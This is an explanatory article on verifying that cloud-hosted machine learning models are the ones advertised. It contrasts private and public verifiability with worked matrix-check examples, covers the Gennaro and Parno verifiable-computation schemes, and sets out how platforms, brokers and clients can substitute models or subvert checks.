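# Public and private verifiability of machine learning models in untrusted cloud services

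## What is checked when a hosted model is verified, and who handles the model?

Machine learning as a service (MLaaS) means renting out a model's predictions, or the training of a model, through a cloud interface. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph or a question, and receives an answer, while the model stays on someone else's computers. A model here is a file of numbers plus the program that applies them. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them.

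Few customers could run the biggest models themselves. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, give the example of Kimi K2, a language model whose weights anyone may download. The smallest installation in one of the model's official deployment guides needs 16 data-centre processors. So customers rent a named model without seeing which model is running. Verifying a hosted model means finding out, by a test or other evidence, whether it is the model named.

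Sometimes the model a customer gets is not the one advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an audit of *shadow APIs*, which are resellers of access to well-known language models (an API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another). One product sold as GPT-5 had the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper model, and another sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B.

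### One classifier, four parties

Suppose a small company, the developer, trains an image classifier (a model that sorts images into categories) to pick out chest scans that need urgent attention. It licenses the classifier to a model broker, who sells access to many models that others built. The broker places the classifier with a cloud company, the platform, which stores and runs it. A clinic buys access, sends in its scans and gets back "urgent" or "not urgent" for each one.

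*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) describes the MLaaS business in terms of these four roles, and hospitals already buy AI this way. In May 2026 Sectra (2026), a Swedish medical imaging company, announced that Grady Health System in Georgia had started using its service for AI applications. Two other firms, Avicenna.ai and Therapixel, make the first models on offer. Sectra handles hosting, updates and support, and expects more than 90,000 examinations a year. A Grady physician said the arrangement replaced dozens of potential vendor contracts. At the university hospital in Göttingen, the same service runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Sectra (2025), so Microsoft fills the fourth role. A senior physician there said one advantage was that the applications come "already validated by Sectra". Neither announcement suggests misconduct, but the hospital is relying on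 the word of Sectra, the broker, which runs the models on Microsoft's machines.

The four parties see different things and can change different things:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data and training code; little of the service after the sale | The model, until it hands over the file, and again at each update |
| Broker | Usually only the model's answers and its paperwork | Which model or service the clinic's requests reach |
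| Platform | The stored file, the running program, the requests and the answers | Any of these |
| Clinic | Its own scans and the answers to them | Only what it sends |

Some of these limits on what each party can see are deliberate. Under the rules in AWS's *Security and intellectual property with Amazon SageMaker AI*, buyers of models on Amazon's cloud marketplace cannot access the model files or the machines that run them, and sellers cannot see the buyers' data. This protects the developer's property and the patients' scans, but it also leaves hardly anyone except the platform able to observe the model and the traffic together.

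These differences are usually described as black-box and white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs, submit them and study the outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights and the intermediate numbers the model computes. Grey-box access covers the many cases in between. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) give a typical investigator for each type. The model's owner has white-box access, a firm that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access through its logs and settings, and an outside regulator has black-box access. They warn that these pairings are not fixed, since the same party may have different access in different incidents. In the clinic's chain, the platform has the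 weights of a model it did not make, and the broker who sells the model may know no more about its internals than the clinic does.

Language models reach users through similar chains. The chain in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) includes a client, an untrusted provider and sometimes an aggregator, which routes requests among providers. The motive for cheating is also much the same everywhere. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes it for image generators, where a provider can serve a cheaper model and charge for the premium one.

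### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The clinic is getting the right model" can mean at least four things:

1. The file claim: the file in the platform's storage is the one the developer licensed.
2. The service claim: the running service uses that model.
3. The answer claim: this particular answer is what that model, run correctly, gives for this scan.
4. The quality claim: the model is accurate, safe or otherwise fit for its job.

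The file claim is the easiest to check, for anyone who has the file. The standard tool is a hash, a short, fixed-length number computed from a file's entire contents. The glossary entry *hash function* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists the properties that make it useful, including that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash of the licensed file, anyone with a copy can recompute it and compare, and a change to even one weight will show. A digital signature also identifies the signer. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed and that nobody has modified the data since, as NIST's *Digital Signatures* explains. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, by Chen, Moody and colleagues, calls this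 non-repudiation, because the signer cannot easily disown the signature later.

Neither tool shows how the weights were produced. Two training runs on the same data do not normally produce identical files, so a matching hash does not show whether the stated training procedure produced the file, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. A reader also cannot infer the model's behaviour by inspecting the weights, as one might with ordinary program code.

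Even if the stored file is correct, the service may be running a different model. The platform could keep the licensed classifier untouched on disk and answer the clinic from a compressed copy that costs less to run. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish hashing files from checking a running service. For their check, the verifier holds a few fingerprint samples, which are test inputs whose answers are likely to change if the model has changed. The recorded answers are $r_i = f(s_i)$, where $f$ is the licensed model and $s_i$ are the test inputs. If the model behind the service, $f'$, gives $f'(s_i) \neq r_i$ for even one input, it is not intact.

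Checking the service claim first requires deciding what counts as the same model. Wu and colleagues specify an advertised model by its family, version, numerical precision, serving settings and interface behaviour. An honest provider may depart from some of these through its choice of software, or may store the weights at lower precision without making that clear. Black-box tests can reveal a difference in behaviour, but not which of these changed or whether anyone meant to deceive. If the platform rounds the classifier's weights to save memory and the diagnoses hardly ever change, the clinic has grounds for complaint only if its contract forbids the rounding.

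In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 responses under six OpenAI model names over two months by repeatedly sending the same request from one account. Each response included a string that, according to OpenAI's documentation, identifies the configuration that produced it. They found between 37 and 223 different strings per name, and the most common string never made up more than 18.8% of the responses, even for names that include a fixed date. Different hardware or serving software could also change the string, so the result is not evidence that OpenAI swapped models. But a customer could not use the name and the string to establish that two requests had reached the same system.

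The answer claim is narrower than the service claim and harder to support. A provider can send most requests to the advertised model and a fraction to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this partial substitution and describes it as invisible in any single response. The clinic might test the service on Monday and find nothing wrong, yet its scan on Tuesday could go to the cheaper model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that cloud clients have no guarantee that an answer is correct or came from the intended model.

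### Proofs, tests and their errors

Cryptography can support the answer claim directly. It starts with a commitment, a short published value that fixes the classifier's weights without revealing them. Whoever made the commitment cannot later pass off other weights under the same value. Each answer can then come with a proof that the committed weights, applied to this scan, give this result. The party that supplies the proof, here the platform, is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier.

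To be useful, such a scheme must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that a false claim passes only with very small probability, whatever the prover does within the computing power the scheme allows for. Soundness thus covers cheating strategies that nobody has thought of. The obstacle is proving time. According to Anchuri and colleagues, existing full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

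Many checks on hosted models are statistical tests instead, with measured rates of false alarms, where the test flags an honest service, and missed detections, where it passes a dishonest one. For the clinic, suppose each test scan has an even chance of exposing an altered classifier, independently of the others. One scan would miss the alteration half the time, and seven scans would all miss it once in 128 attempts.

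Real tests of language models have to tolerate more noise. *API-TAIL*, which works from returned text alone, had a false-alarm rate of at most 0.069 on each of 26 honest services. When a provider diverted 10% of requests to a substitute model, the test detected it with probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. If ten of 100 providers cheated this way, the test at those limits would flag about seven of them and about six of the honest providers, so only slightly more than half of its accusations would be right. The detection figures come from trials with six substitute models. A provider who designed a substitute to beat the test might evade it more often, whereas a soundness guarantee would cover that provider too.

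### What a faithful service leaves open

A developer can train a poor classifier, or hide a trigger in it that forces a wrong answer, and every check on the file, the service and the answers will still pass, because the clinic is getting the model it paid for.

Ristea and Mavroudis show how the quality claim depends on the others. Someone who says "this system is safe" is claiming both that somebody evaluated a certain configuration and found it safe, and that people who later use the system under that name reach the same configuration. The Grady physician spoke of a library of "FDA-cleared tools", meaning tools cleared by the US medical regulator. Clearance is evidence of quality for the product the regulator reviewed. Only evidence about the service or the answers can help show whether that product processed this morning's scans.

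*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists as a misconception the idea that logging a model's training data and answers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to rewrite, makes the model trustworthy. A log entry about training data does not prove what the data contained. Even if the data were known exactly, it would not determine how the model behaves, because the training procedure and computing environment also affect its behavior. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a more ambitious goal, in which a user could verify that an answer came from a specific model, trained by a specific algorithm on a specific dataset. Even with this full record of an answer's origin, the clinic would still need clinical trials to know how often such answers are right.

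### Ownership is a different aim

Model ownership protection shares much of this vocabulary but has nearly the opposite goal. Typically, a developer suspects a rival of selling a stolen copy of a model. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), the thief alters the copy without hurting its performance and then offers it through an API. The owner queries the suspect model with prepared inputs, which must still produce the answers that identify the stolen model despite the alterations.

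The clinic needs test inputs whose answers change if anyone tampers with the model. Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, make the same distinction between robust watermarks, which identify a model's copyright holder, and fragile ones, which reveal alterations such as backdoors or compression. The difference matters because researchers in both fields use the word "fingerprints". An ownership fingerprint that works well would still match a compressed or backdoored copy of the classifier, because it is designed to survive such changes.

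### Who can check, and on whose word?

In the clinic's chain, the party that needs the result of a check often cannot run it. The platform can hash the stored file, but the clinic does not have the file, so it must trust the platform to report the result. The developer can try a secret set of test scans on the service, but the clinic must then trust the developer. This second kind of check is private because it works only for whoever holds the secret, and it fails once the platform learns the secret. A public check would be open to the clinic or anyone else, and would work even if the platform knew everything the checkers know. The question for each method and each of the four claims is who can check the claim and whom they must trust.

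## What separates private from public verifiability?

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network layer is matrix multiplication, which multiplies a table of weights by a table of numbers computed from the input. A client can check such a product far faster than it can recompute it. The method, named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, is simple enough to work by hand, and it shows why catching a cheater depends heavily on what the cheater knows.

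Suppose a platform returns a matrix $C$ and claims that $C = AB$. The client picks a random vector $r$, computes $Br$, multiplies the result by $A$ and compares it with $Cr$. If $C$ is correct, the two always agree. This saves work because the client only multiplies matrices by vectors. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million.

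Take these two matrices and their true product:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The platform instead returns

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}20&21\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

With $r=(1,1)$, the client finds $Br=(11,15)$ and $A(Br)=(41,93)$. It also finds $Cr=(41,93)$, so the false product passes. One entry of $C$ is too high by 1 and its neighbour is too low by 1, and the errors cancel because this $r$ adds the two entries. With $r=(1,2)$, the client finds $A(Br)=(63,143)$ but $Cr=(62,143)$, so it catches the platform.

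The error $D = C - AB$ has the first row $(1,-1)$ and a second row of zeros, so the check misses it exactly when $r_1 = r_2$. This happens with probability $1/2$ if the client draws each entry of $r$ from 0 and 1, and $1/100$ if it draws from the numbers 0 to 99. These probabilities are upper bounds for false products of any size, because at least one entry of $D$ is not zero, and once the client has drawn the rest of $r$, at most one value of the number multiplying that entry can cancel the error. With $N$ equally likely values for each number, a false product passes with probability at most $1/N$, and $k$ independent vectors reduce this bound to $1/N^k$.

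The check assumes that the platform settled on $C$ without knowing $r$. If the platform knows that the client will use $r=(1,2)$, it can raise the top-left entry by 2 and lower its neighbour by 1. The two errors contribute $2\times1-1\times2=0$, and the check passes. Such an error exists for every $r$ with two or more entries, so a platform that knows $r$ can always get a wrong $C$ past the check.

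The client can keep $r$ from the platform by drawing it only after $C$ arrives. The check is then public, because the client can publish $r$ without helping the platform cheat, and anyone else who has the three matrices can draw their own vector.

The other way is to choose the vector in advance and keep it secret. Suppose $A$ holds the weights of the classifier's first layer and $B$ holds the clinic's own input. The developer picks a secret row vector $s=(1,2)$, computes $sA=(7,10)$, and gives the clinic both vectors. The clinic can now test whether $(sA)B = sC$ without seeing $A$, which is an advantage for hosted models. For the true product both sides are $(105,122)$, while the false product gives $(106,121)$ on the right. Together, $s$ and $sA$ are the clinic's verification key, meaning the data needed to run a check. The key is useless if the platform learns $s$, so this is a private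 check. It differs from the previous check mainly in when the vector is chosen and who may know it.

### Test inputs as secrets

The same reasoning applies to a whole model. *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) builds its method from a simple one. In the simple method, the clinic uses an old scan for which it already knows the classifier's correct answer. It sends the old and new scans together in random order, and accepts the new answer only if the answer for the old scan is correct. A platform that wants to falsify the new answer has to guess which scan is new, and it guesses wrong half the time.

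This works only if the platform cannot tell the two scans apart, and it might recognise an old one. Chung and colleagues therefore used fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so that every input looks alike. They also used more inputs. If the clinic sends ten separately encrypted copies of the new scan mixed with ten encrypted tests, for example, the platform can cheat undetected only by giving the same false answer on all ten copies and a correct answer on all ten tests. To do that, it must pick out the ten copies from the 20 inputs, and only one of the 184,756 possible selections is correct.

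The tests work only once. If the clinic sent the same ten the next day with a different scan, the platform would recognise them and could answer them correctly while lying about the new scan. Chung and colleagues solved this by running the whole exchange under a further layer of encryption, which hides the tests from the platform even while it computes on them. Anyone who publishes a fixed list of test scans with expected answers has the same problem without this protection, because the platform can store the list and look the answers up.

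### The secret-key definition

*Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) began the formal study of such checks, under the name verifiable computation. In its setting, a client with little computing power sends inputs to a stronger but untrusted worker, which returns each result with a proof. Checking the proof must take much less effort than computing the function.

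In their scheme, the client first rewrites the function as a circuit of logic gates. For every wire, it generates two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. It then scrambles the gates so that someone who holds one label for each input wire can work out only the correct label for each output wire. To pass off a wrong answer, the worker would need the other output label, which it could only guess. As Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway describe it, the client hands over the transformed function once and later maps each input quickly into a garbled form.

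A scrambled circuit is normally safe for only one input, because a second would expose more labels. Gennaro and colleagues made it reusable by encrypting the input labels afresh each time with fully homomorphic encryption. The client prepares the circuit once, which takes work proportional to the circuit's size. After that, the work of checking each answer depends on the answer's length. The worker learns nothing about the inputs or the results, so the scheme would suit data such as patients' scans.

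The client must keep the list of labels secret, because a worker who obtained it could return any output label it liked. The client is therefore a designated verifier, the only party a private check is meant to convince.

### The public definition

In 2012, *How to Delegate and Verify in Public*, by Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan, replaced the secrets with keys that the client could publish. Its example is also a clinic, where a doctor chooses a computationally demanding analysis and prepares it once. Lab assistants submit the inputs, and patients fetch the results from the cloud and check them without involving the doctor or the assistants.

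Both definitions have the same four steps. Buchmann, Demirel and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of Verifiable Computing Techniques Providing Private and Public Verification*, restate the secret-key form, which is set beside the public form here:

| Step | Secret-key form | Public form |
|---|---|---|
| KeyGen, run once for a function $F$ | Makes a secret key for the client and an evaluation key for the worker | Makes a public key $PK_F$ and an evaluation key $EK_F$ |
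| ProbGen, run for each input $x$ | Uses the secret key; makes an encoded input $\sigma_x$ and a value $\rho_x$ that the client keeps private | Uses $PK_F$; makes an encoded input $\sigma_x$ and a verification key $VK_x$ that anyone may have |
| Compute, run by the worker | Turns $\sigma_x$ into a reply, using the evaluation key | The same |
| Verify | Uses the secret key and $\rho_x$; outputs the result or rejects | Uses only $VK_x$; outputs the result or rejects |

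Outsourcing is worthwhile only if ProbGen and Verify together take less computation than $F$ itself. KeyGen may take more, since the client reuses its keys for many inputs.

Publishing a key does not by itself make a scheme publicly verifiable. The scheme must also remain sound afterwards. Parno and colleagues express this as a game between an honest examiner and an adversary who plays the worker:

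1. The examiner runs KeyGen for $F$ and gives the adversary both the public key and the evaluation key.
2. The adversary picks any input $x^*$ it likes.
3. The examiner runs ProbGen on $x^*$ and gives the adversary the encoded input and the verification key $VK_{x^*}$.
4. The adversary sends back a reply.
5. The adversary wins if Verify accepts the reply and outputs something other than $F(x^*)$.

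The scheme is secure if every adversary with feasible computing power has only a negligible probability of winning. A probability is negligible if it falls faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the designers increase the security parameter, which sets key lengths.

In step 3 the adversary receives everything a patient would use to check the answer, so it can test replies before sending one. The stored-vector check from the first example fails this game because its verification key contains $s$. A list of test scans with their expected answers also fails.

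### A key that recognises answers without helping to forge them

The construction by Parno and colleagues suits a classifier with two answers, such as "urgent" and "not urgent". It uses attribute-based encryption, in which each decryption key is tied to a function and each encrypted message to an input. A key decrypts a message only if its function outputs 1 on the message's input.

For each scan, the lab assistant generates two long random messages, $m_0$ and $m_1$. She encrypts them so that the platform's keys can decrypt one only if the classifier's answer is "urgent" and the other only if it is "not urgent". The platform can therefore decrypt exactly one message, which it sends back. The assistant also publishes $g(m_0)$ and $g(m_1)$, where $g$ is a one-way function, easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A patient applies $g$ to the platform's reply to see which published value it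 matches, and rejects the reply if it matches neither.

The platform can use the two published values to recognise a valid reply, but not to work out the message it was unable to open. In the matrix example, a cheater who knows the vector used to check the product can build a wrong product that passes.

Private and public verifiability differ in the same way as message authentication codes and digital signatures. With a message authentication code, the sender and receiver share a key, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. With a digital signature, anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not to forge one. Parno and colleagues therefore call the worker's proof a "signature on computation".

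Their construction was far from able to handle a real chest-scan classifier. The efficient version handled only Boolean formulas, a restricted kind of logic circuit, and needed a separate copy for every bit of output. Its security proof covered only adversaries who choose the input they will cheat on before they see the keys. Proof systems that can handle neural networks came later. In *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing*, Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen (2023) observe a steep increase in the use of zero-knowledge proofs for public verification. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

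Private schemes still had some advantages. Among the systems that Buchmann and colleagues surveyed in 2016, those based on fully homomorphic encryption were all privately verifiable and hid both inputs and outputs, though they were too slow for practical use. Two of the better-known public systems, Pinocchio and Geppetto, hid neither inputs nor outputs. ADSNARK offered both private and public proofs, and the private ones were more efficient. A client that doesn't need to convince anyone else may reasonably prefer private verification.

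Public checking can still keep a diagnosis private. Slides by Fiore (2024) use the same steps in their public form but split the last one into verification and decoding. Anyone can verify the worker's encoded reply with public data, but only the holder of a secret key can decode it. An auditor could then confirm that the platform had processed a scan correctly without learning the result.

### Submitting inputs and checking answers are separate rights

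Parno and colleagues distinguish public verification from *public delegation*, which lets anyone submit an input for verifiable computation. In the secret-key scheme, ProbGen requires the client's secret, so a lab assistant could submit a scan only if the doctor shared the secret. With public delegation, the assistant needs only the public key.

A scheme can offer public delegation or public verification without the other. With public delegation alone, any assistant can submit a scan, but only she can check the answer because doing so requires a private value that she keeps. With public verification alone, every patient can check the answer, but only the doctor can submit scans. The terms vary between authors. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, working at the same time as Parno and colleagues, used "public verifiability" for roughly what Parno and colleagues call public delegation, and their protocol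 did not let outsiders check answers.

The distinction matters for hosted models because a broker might want every customer to be able to send verifiable requests, while a regulator might want to check answers to other people's requests.

### When a rejection gives the secret away

A private check can also fail gradually. Suppose the clinic keeps using the secret vector $s=(1,2)$, and the platform can see which answers the clinic accepts. The platform adds 1 to the top entry of a column and subtracts 1 from the entry below. The clinic rejects the product, so the platform learns that the two entries of $s$ differ. Next it adds 2 to the top entry and subtracts 1 from the entry below. Because $1\times2-2\times1=0$, the clinic accepts, and the platform learns that the second entry of $s$ is twice the first. It can now falsify every later product undetected by adding multiples of the same error.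 If both entries of $s$ are integers from 1 to 10, only 63 ratios are possible, so the platform needs at most 63 attempts.

Drawing $s$ from an enormous range makes this kind of guessing hopeless, but in the 2010 scheme the worker can learn secrets faster. It computes on encrypted labels and can prepare a reply that is valid only if a particular bit of a label is 0, so whether the client accepts or rejects the reply reveals that bit. By repeating this, the worker can recover whole labels. Parno and colleagues call the general weakness the rejection problem and point to concrete attacks of this kind on the 2010 scheme and two others.

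Chung and colleagues let clients either hide every accept-or-reject decision from the worker or repeat the computationally intensive preparation after each rejection. A paying customer would struggle to hide its decisions. A clinic that catches the platform cheating will want to complain, ask for a refund or switch providers, and any of these would reveal that the check had failed. Buchmann and colleagues treat the weaker guarantee as acceptable if the client stops using the scheme at the first wrong result. This works when errors are signs of fraud, but less well when a faulty network connection can also corrupt a reply.

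The 2012 scheme does not have this problem because verification depends on the public key and on fresh random values for each input, with no long-lived secret. The worker could have run Verify itself, so it learns nothing from the outcome. Parno and colleagues note that any scheme with public delegation has the same protection, even if outsiders cannot check its answers.

### Trust moves to whoever makes the keys

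In the security game, an honest examiner runs KeyGen and ProbGen. In practice, someone must take that role, and Parno and colleagues state that everyone who submits inputs or checks outputs must trust the party that prepared the function, who is the doctor in their example. Whoever runs KeyGen decides which function the keys belong to. If the platform ran KeyGen on a compressed copy of the classifier, every patient's check would pass, but the checks would show only that the answers were computed correctly from the compressed copy.

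In the construction by Parno and colleagues, the patients must also trust the lab assistant, because she knows both random messages. If she passed them to the platform, it could make either answer look correct. They propose that ProbGen also produce a zero-knowledge proof that the verification key is correct, though they note that its practicality depends on the encryption scheme. This proof would expose a badly made key, such as one made for a different patient's scan. But an assistant who made the key properly could still leak the two messages, and the patients would still have to trust the doctor.

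The 2012 definition is therefore public with respect to the worker, which may know every published key as long as it does not collude with the people who made them.

### How machine learning researchers use the words

The phrase "private verifiability" has a somewhat different history in machine learning, where *PublicCheck* cites it from *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018), which is about model ownership. An owner trains a network to give prearranged wrong answers to certain secret images, and later uses these to show that a suspect network is a copy. The owner has a secret marking key and a verification key. In the private version, the check needs both keys, so the owner can convince a third party only by handing them over and must trust that party to be honest and not release them.

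In their public version, the third party has only the verification key and the suspect model, and checks the model by putting questions to the owner. Anyone can run this check, but only if the owner takes part. Under Parno and colleagues' definition of public verifiability, by contrast, a patient can check an answer after everyone who helped prepare it has gone offline.

The two versions of *PublicCheck* use "public" in yet other ways. In the first draft, from March 2022, Wang and colleagues call verification public when the fingerprint patterns are available to everyone, including adversaries, which sounds like the cryptographers' condition. But they also assume that each fingerprint sample will be used only once, because repeated use gives an attacker more chance to manipulate the outcome. An appendix suggests keeping the samples in a distributed file store and recording their addresses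 on a blockchain. Even in that scheme, users identify themselves and receive samples encrypted for them alone.

The final version shifts the emphasis to dishonest service providers, describing private verification as assuming an honest provider and public verification as not assuming one. Cryptographers would draw the distinction differently, because the worker is already considered an adversary in a privately verifiable scheme, which assumes instead that the worker has not learned the secret.

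The final design also includes an independent verification server that all parties trust. The developer gives it the licensed model and some encrypted sample data. Paying customers receive about seven samples with their expected answers, and each customer is meant to use a sample only once within a limited period. Wang and colleagues allow for an adversary who knows the deployed model in full and has collected other samples. The method's resistance to such an adversary is an experimental question. But a platform that knows which samples a customer will send can look up the expected answers and pass verification with any model.

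Under Parno and colleagues' definition, this check is private. A trusted server gives out its secrets in disposable portions, so many more people can use the check than if only the developer held it. The clinic, for example, could test the service without asking the platform or the broker. However, the check is not sound against a platform that knows what the checker knows.

### Four questions behind one word

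Much of the confusion comes from using "public" to answer four different questions:

1. Who may run the check?
2. What may the cheater know without breaking it?
3. Does the result convince someone who was not there?
4. Whom must everyone trust when the keys or test inputs are made?

The schemes described so far answer them differently:

| Check | Who may run it | What the cheater may know | Whether a pass convinces outsiders | Who needs trust at setup |
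|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix check with a stored secret vector | Holders of the vector | Anything except the vector | Only if they trust the holder | Whoever made the vector |
| Matrix check with a vector drawn after the answer | Anyone with all three matrices | Everything, once it has committed to its answer | Yes, by drawing a new vector | Nobody, if the matrices are the right ones |
| Secret-key scheme of Gennaro and colleagues | The client | Neither the secret key nor the client's decisions | Only if they trust the client | The client |
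| Public scheme of Parno and colleagues | Anyone with the verification key | All the published keys | Yes, if they trust the setup | Whoever ran KeyGen and ProbGen |
| Final *PublicCheck* design of Wang and colleagues | Paying customers and others whom the server supplies | The model and other samples, but not the samples in use | Only if they trust the server and the customer's record | The verification server and the developer |

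The column on outsiders covers only replies that pass the check. If the clinic takes the platform to court under the public scheme, a reply that passes is good evidence of what the classifier answered, because the clinic could not have forged it without help from whoever made the keys. A reply that fails is poor evidence against the platform, because anyone can make up an invalid reply and claim that the platform sent it. The clinic therefore needs the platform to digitally sign each reply, so that the platform cannot later deny sending it. A judge can then repeat the check using the signed reply and a signed or agreed record of the input.

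A private check leaves the clinic in a weaker position even if the platform signs everything. The judge would also need the secret, and would have to believe that the clinic did not invent it after seeing the reply. A vector or list of expected answers chosen afterwards can make an honest platform look guilty or a dishonest one look innocent. The clinic could reduce this problem by publishing a commitment to its secret beforehand and opening it in court. The judge would then know that the clinic had not changed the secret, but could only be sure the expected answers were right if someone the judge trusts had run the licensed model. Revealing the secret in open court also prevents the clinic from using it again.

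## Why can the cloud platform, the broker and the client not be trusted?

The clinic treats the platform as untrusted because it has no good way to tell whether the platform is honest. It therefore wants a check that still works if the platform cheats, though it isn't accusing the platform of cheating. The same applies to the broker, and the developer must treat the clinic the same way. The platform, the broker and the clinic can all gain from a false result, and all can interfere with the check.

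### The platform can alter the model and the evidence

The platform's most ordinary motive for altering a model is to save money. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory the model needs by three-quarters, so the platform can run it on fewer or cheaper machines and charge the same price. Wang and colleagues call compression a weak attack but the worst case for a checker, because a compressed model behaves much like the original. A malicious platform might instead add a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the classifier give a wrong answer on chosen scans.

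Someone can alter the classifier during upload, in storage, or while it is answering requests. Outsiders can exploit weaknesses in the upload connection or the storage system, so an honest platform may serve an altered classifier without knowing it. A dishonest platform can alter or replace the classifier directly, because it holds the weights and decides which program answers the clinic.

The platform can also lie about the check. If the clinic asks for the hash of the classifier, the platform can copy it from the developer's website. If the clinic does not know the correct hash, the platform can publish the hash of the altered file and call it official.

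Results on test scans are harder to fake, but only if the platform cannot recognise the scans. Suppose the clinic sends 1,000 scans a month, seven of which are tests. If the platform can identify those seven, it can run the licensed classifier on them and a compressed copy on the other 993. It would then pass every test while saving money on more than 99% of the scans.

The platform can also treat any doubtful scan as a test, because a wrong guess only means running the licensed classifier once more. Missing a test is worse, but it doesn't always expose the compressed copy. If the platform recognises each test nine times in ten, and a missed test exposes the copy half the time, the service has about a 70% chance of passing all seven tests. A platform that already has the test scans can improve its chances further by training the altered classifier to give the expected answers to them, as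 Wang and colleagues point out.

### The broker may not know what it is selling

A broker earns the difference between what it charges and what it pays. Suppose it charges the clinic 11 cents per scan and pays 10 cents for the licensed classifier, while a rough imitation costs 1 cent. If the broker sends one scan in ten to the imitation, its average cost falls to 9.1 cents and its profit rises from 1 cent per scan to 1.9. If it picks those scans at random, seven test scans will all reach the licensed classifier almost half the time.

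The broker sits between the clinic and everyone else, so it can interfere with the check without changing the model. It can send queries it suspects are tests to the real classifier, remove any label that shows which model answered, or advertise a check that nobody else can repeat. Several resellers of language models now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, according to *Real Money, Fake Models*.

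An honest broker can still mislead the clinic, because it usually cannot inspect the model and may be buying from another broker who cannot inspect it either. Attackers can also get into the software that passes requests along. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how a criminal group planted credential-stealing code in several software projects in early 2026, including LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that connects companies to many language models. The attackers wanted passwords and access keys, but malicious code in a gateway could also redirect requests or alter the responses.

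### The client can leak, copy and complain

Some checks give the clinic test scans that it has to keep secret, and it can't be trusted to do so, even though it has the most to lose from a bad classifier. After finishing its own test, it loses nothing by posting the scans and expected answers online or selling them to the platform. The next clinic to receive the same scans would then be running a test that the platform has already seen.

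Clients may also copy the model through *distillation*, which means sending it many requests and training another model to imitate the answers. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google blocked such attempts throughout 2025 and attributed them to private companies and researchers around the world. Techzine reports that by September 2026 some campaigns against Google's models had exceeded 100 million prompts. Developers therefore have a good reason to return as little detail as possible with each answer, for example by withholding the probabilities behind it, but this leaves honest clients with less to check.

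A broker could also commit fraud by selling a successful copy under the original's name. The more closely the copy imitated the original, the less likely an output test would be to expose it.

Clients can also make false complaints. A clinic that wants its money back has a motive to invent the expected answers in a private test. Customers already cheat sellers of AI access in a simpler way. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes buyers who use up their access and then ask their card company to reverse the payment. The clinic and a platform accused of substitution therefore both need evidence of what the platform delivered.

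### When the parties work together

A check that works against each party alone may fail if two of them cooperate. In the simplest case, the platform acts alone by posing as a client. In the design by Wang and colleagues, a trusted server gives paying customers samples from a large pool. Suppose the platform opens enough accounts to collect 80% of the pool. When the clinic draws its seven samples, the platform will already have all seven about 21% of the time, and otherwise it will usually risk being caught on only one or two.

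Opening many accounts is not difficult. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a publicly available script that its developers say can register for premium language model accounts, get past the tests meant to block automated sign-ups, and confirm the accounts by text message. Limiting each customer to a few samples is therefore a weak defence unless the server knows who its customers are. The server can also keep adding new samples, but the platform can keep buying them.

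The broker and the platform may be the same company or share their records. The broker knows which client sent a request and the platform sees its contents, so together they can look for clients who behave like testers. The broker could also warn the platform that a client has just complained and is likely to start checking.

Collusion between the developer and the platform is the hardest for the clinic to guard against. The developer supplies the licensed classifier used as the standard of comparison, and in a private check it also holds the secret. If the developer gets a share of the platform's savings, it can give the platform the test scans or falsely report that every check passed. Even with a public check, the clinic would depend on the developer to name the right model.

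### What an audit of resellers found

*Real Money, Fake Models* provides field evidence about brokers that resell access to language models. These brokers, called shadow APIs, sell access through their own accounts, do not document where requests go, and get around the model makers' regional restrictions. The researchers excluded cloud companies and routing services that disclose their suppliers.

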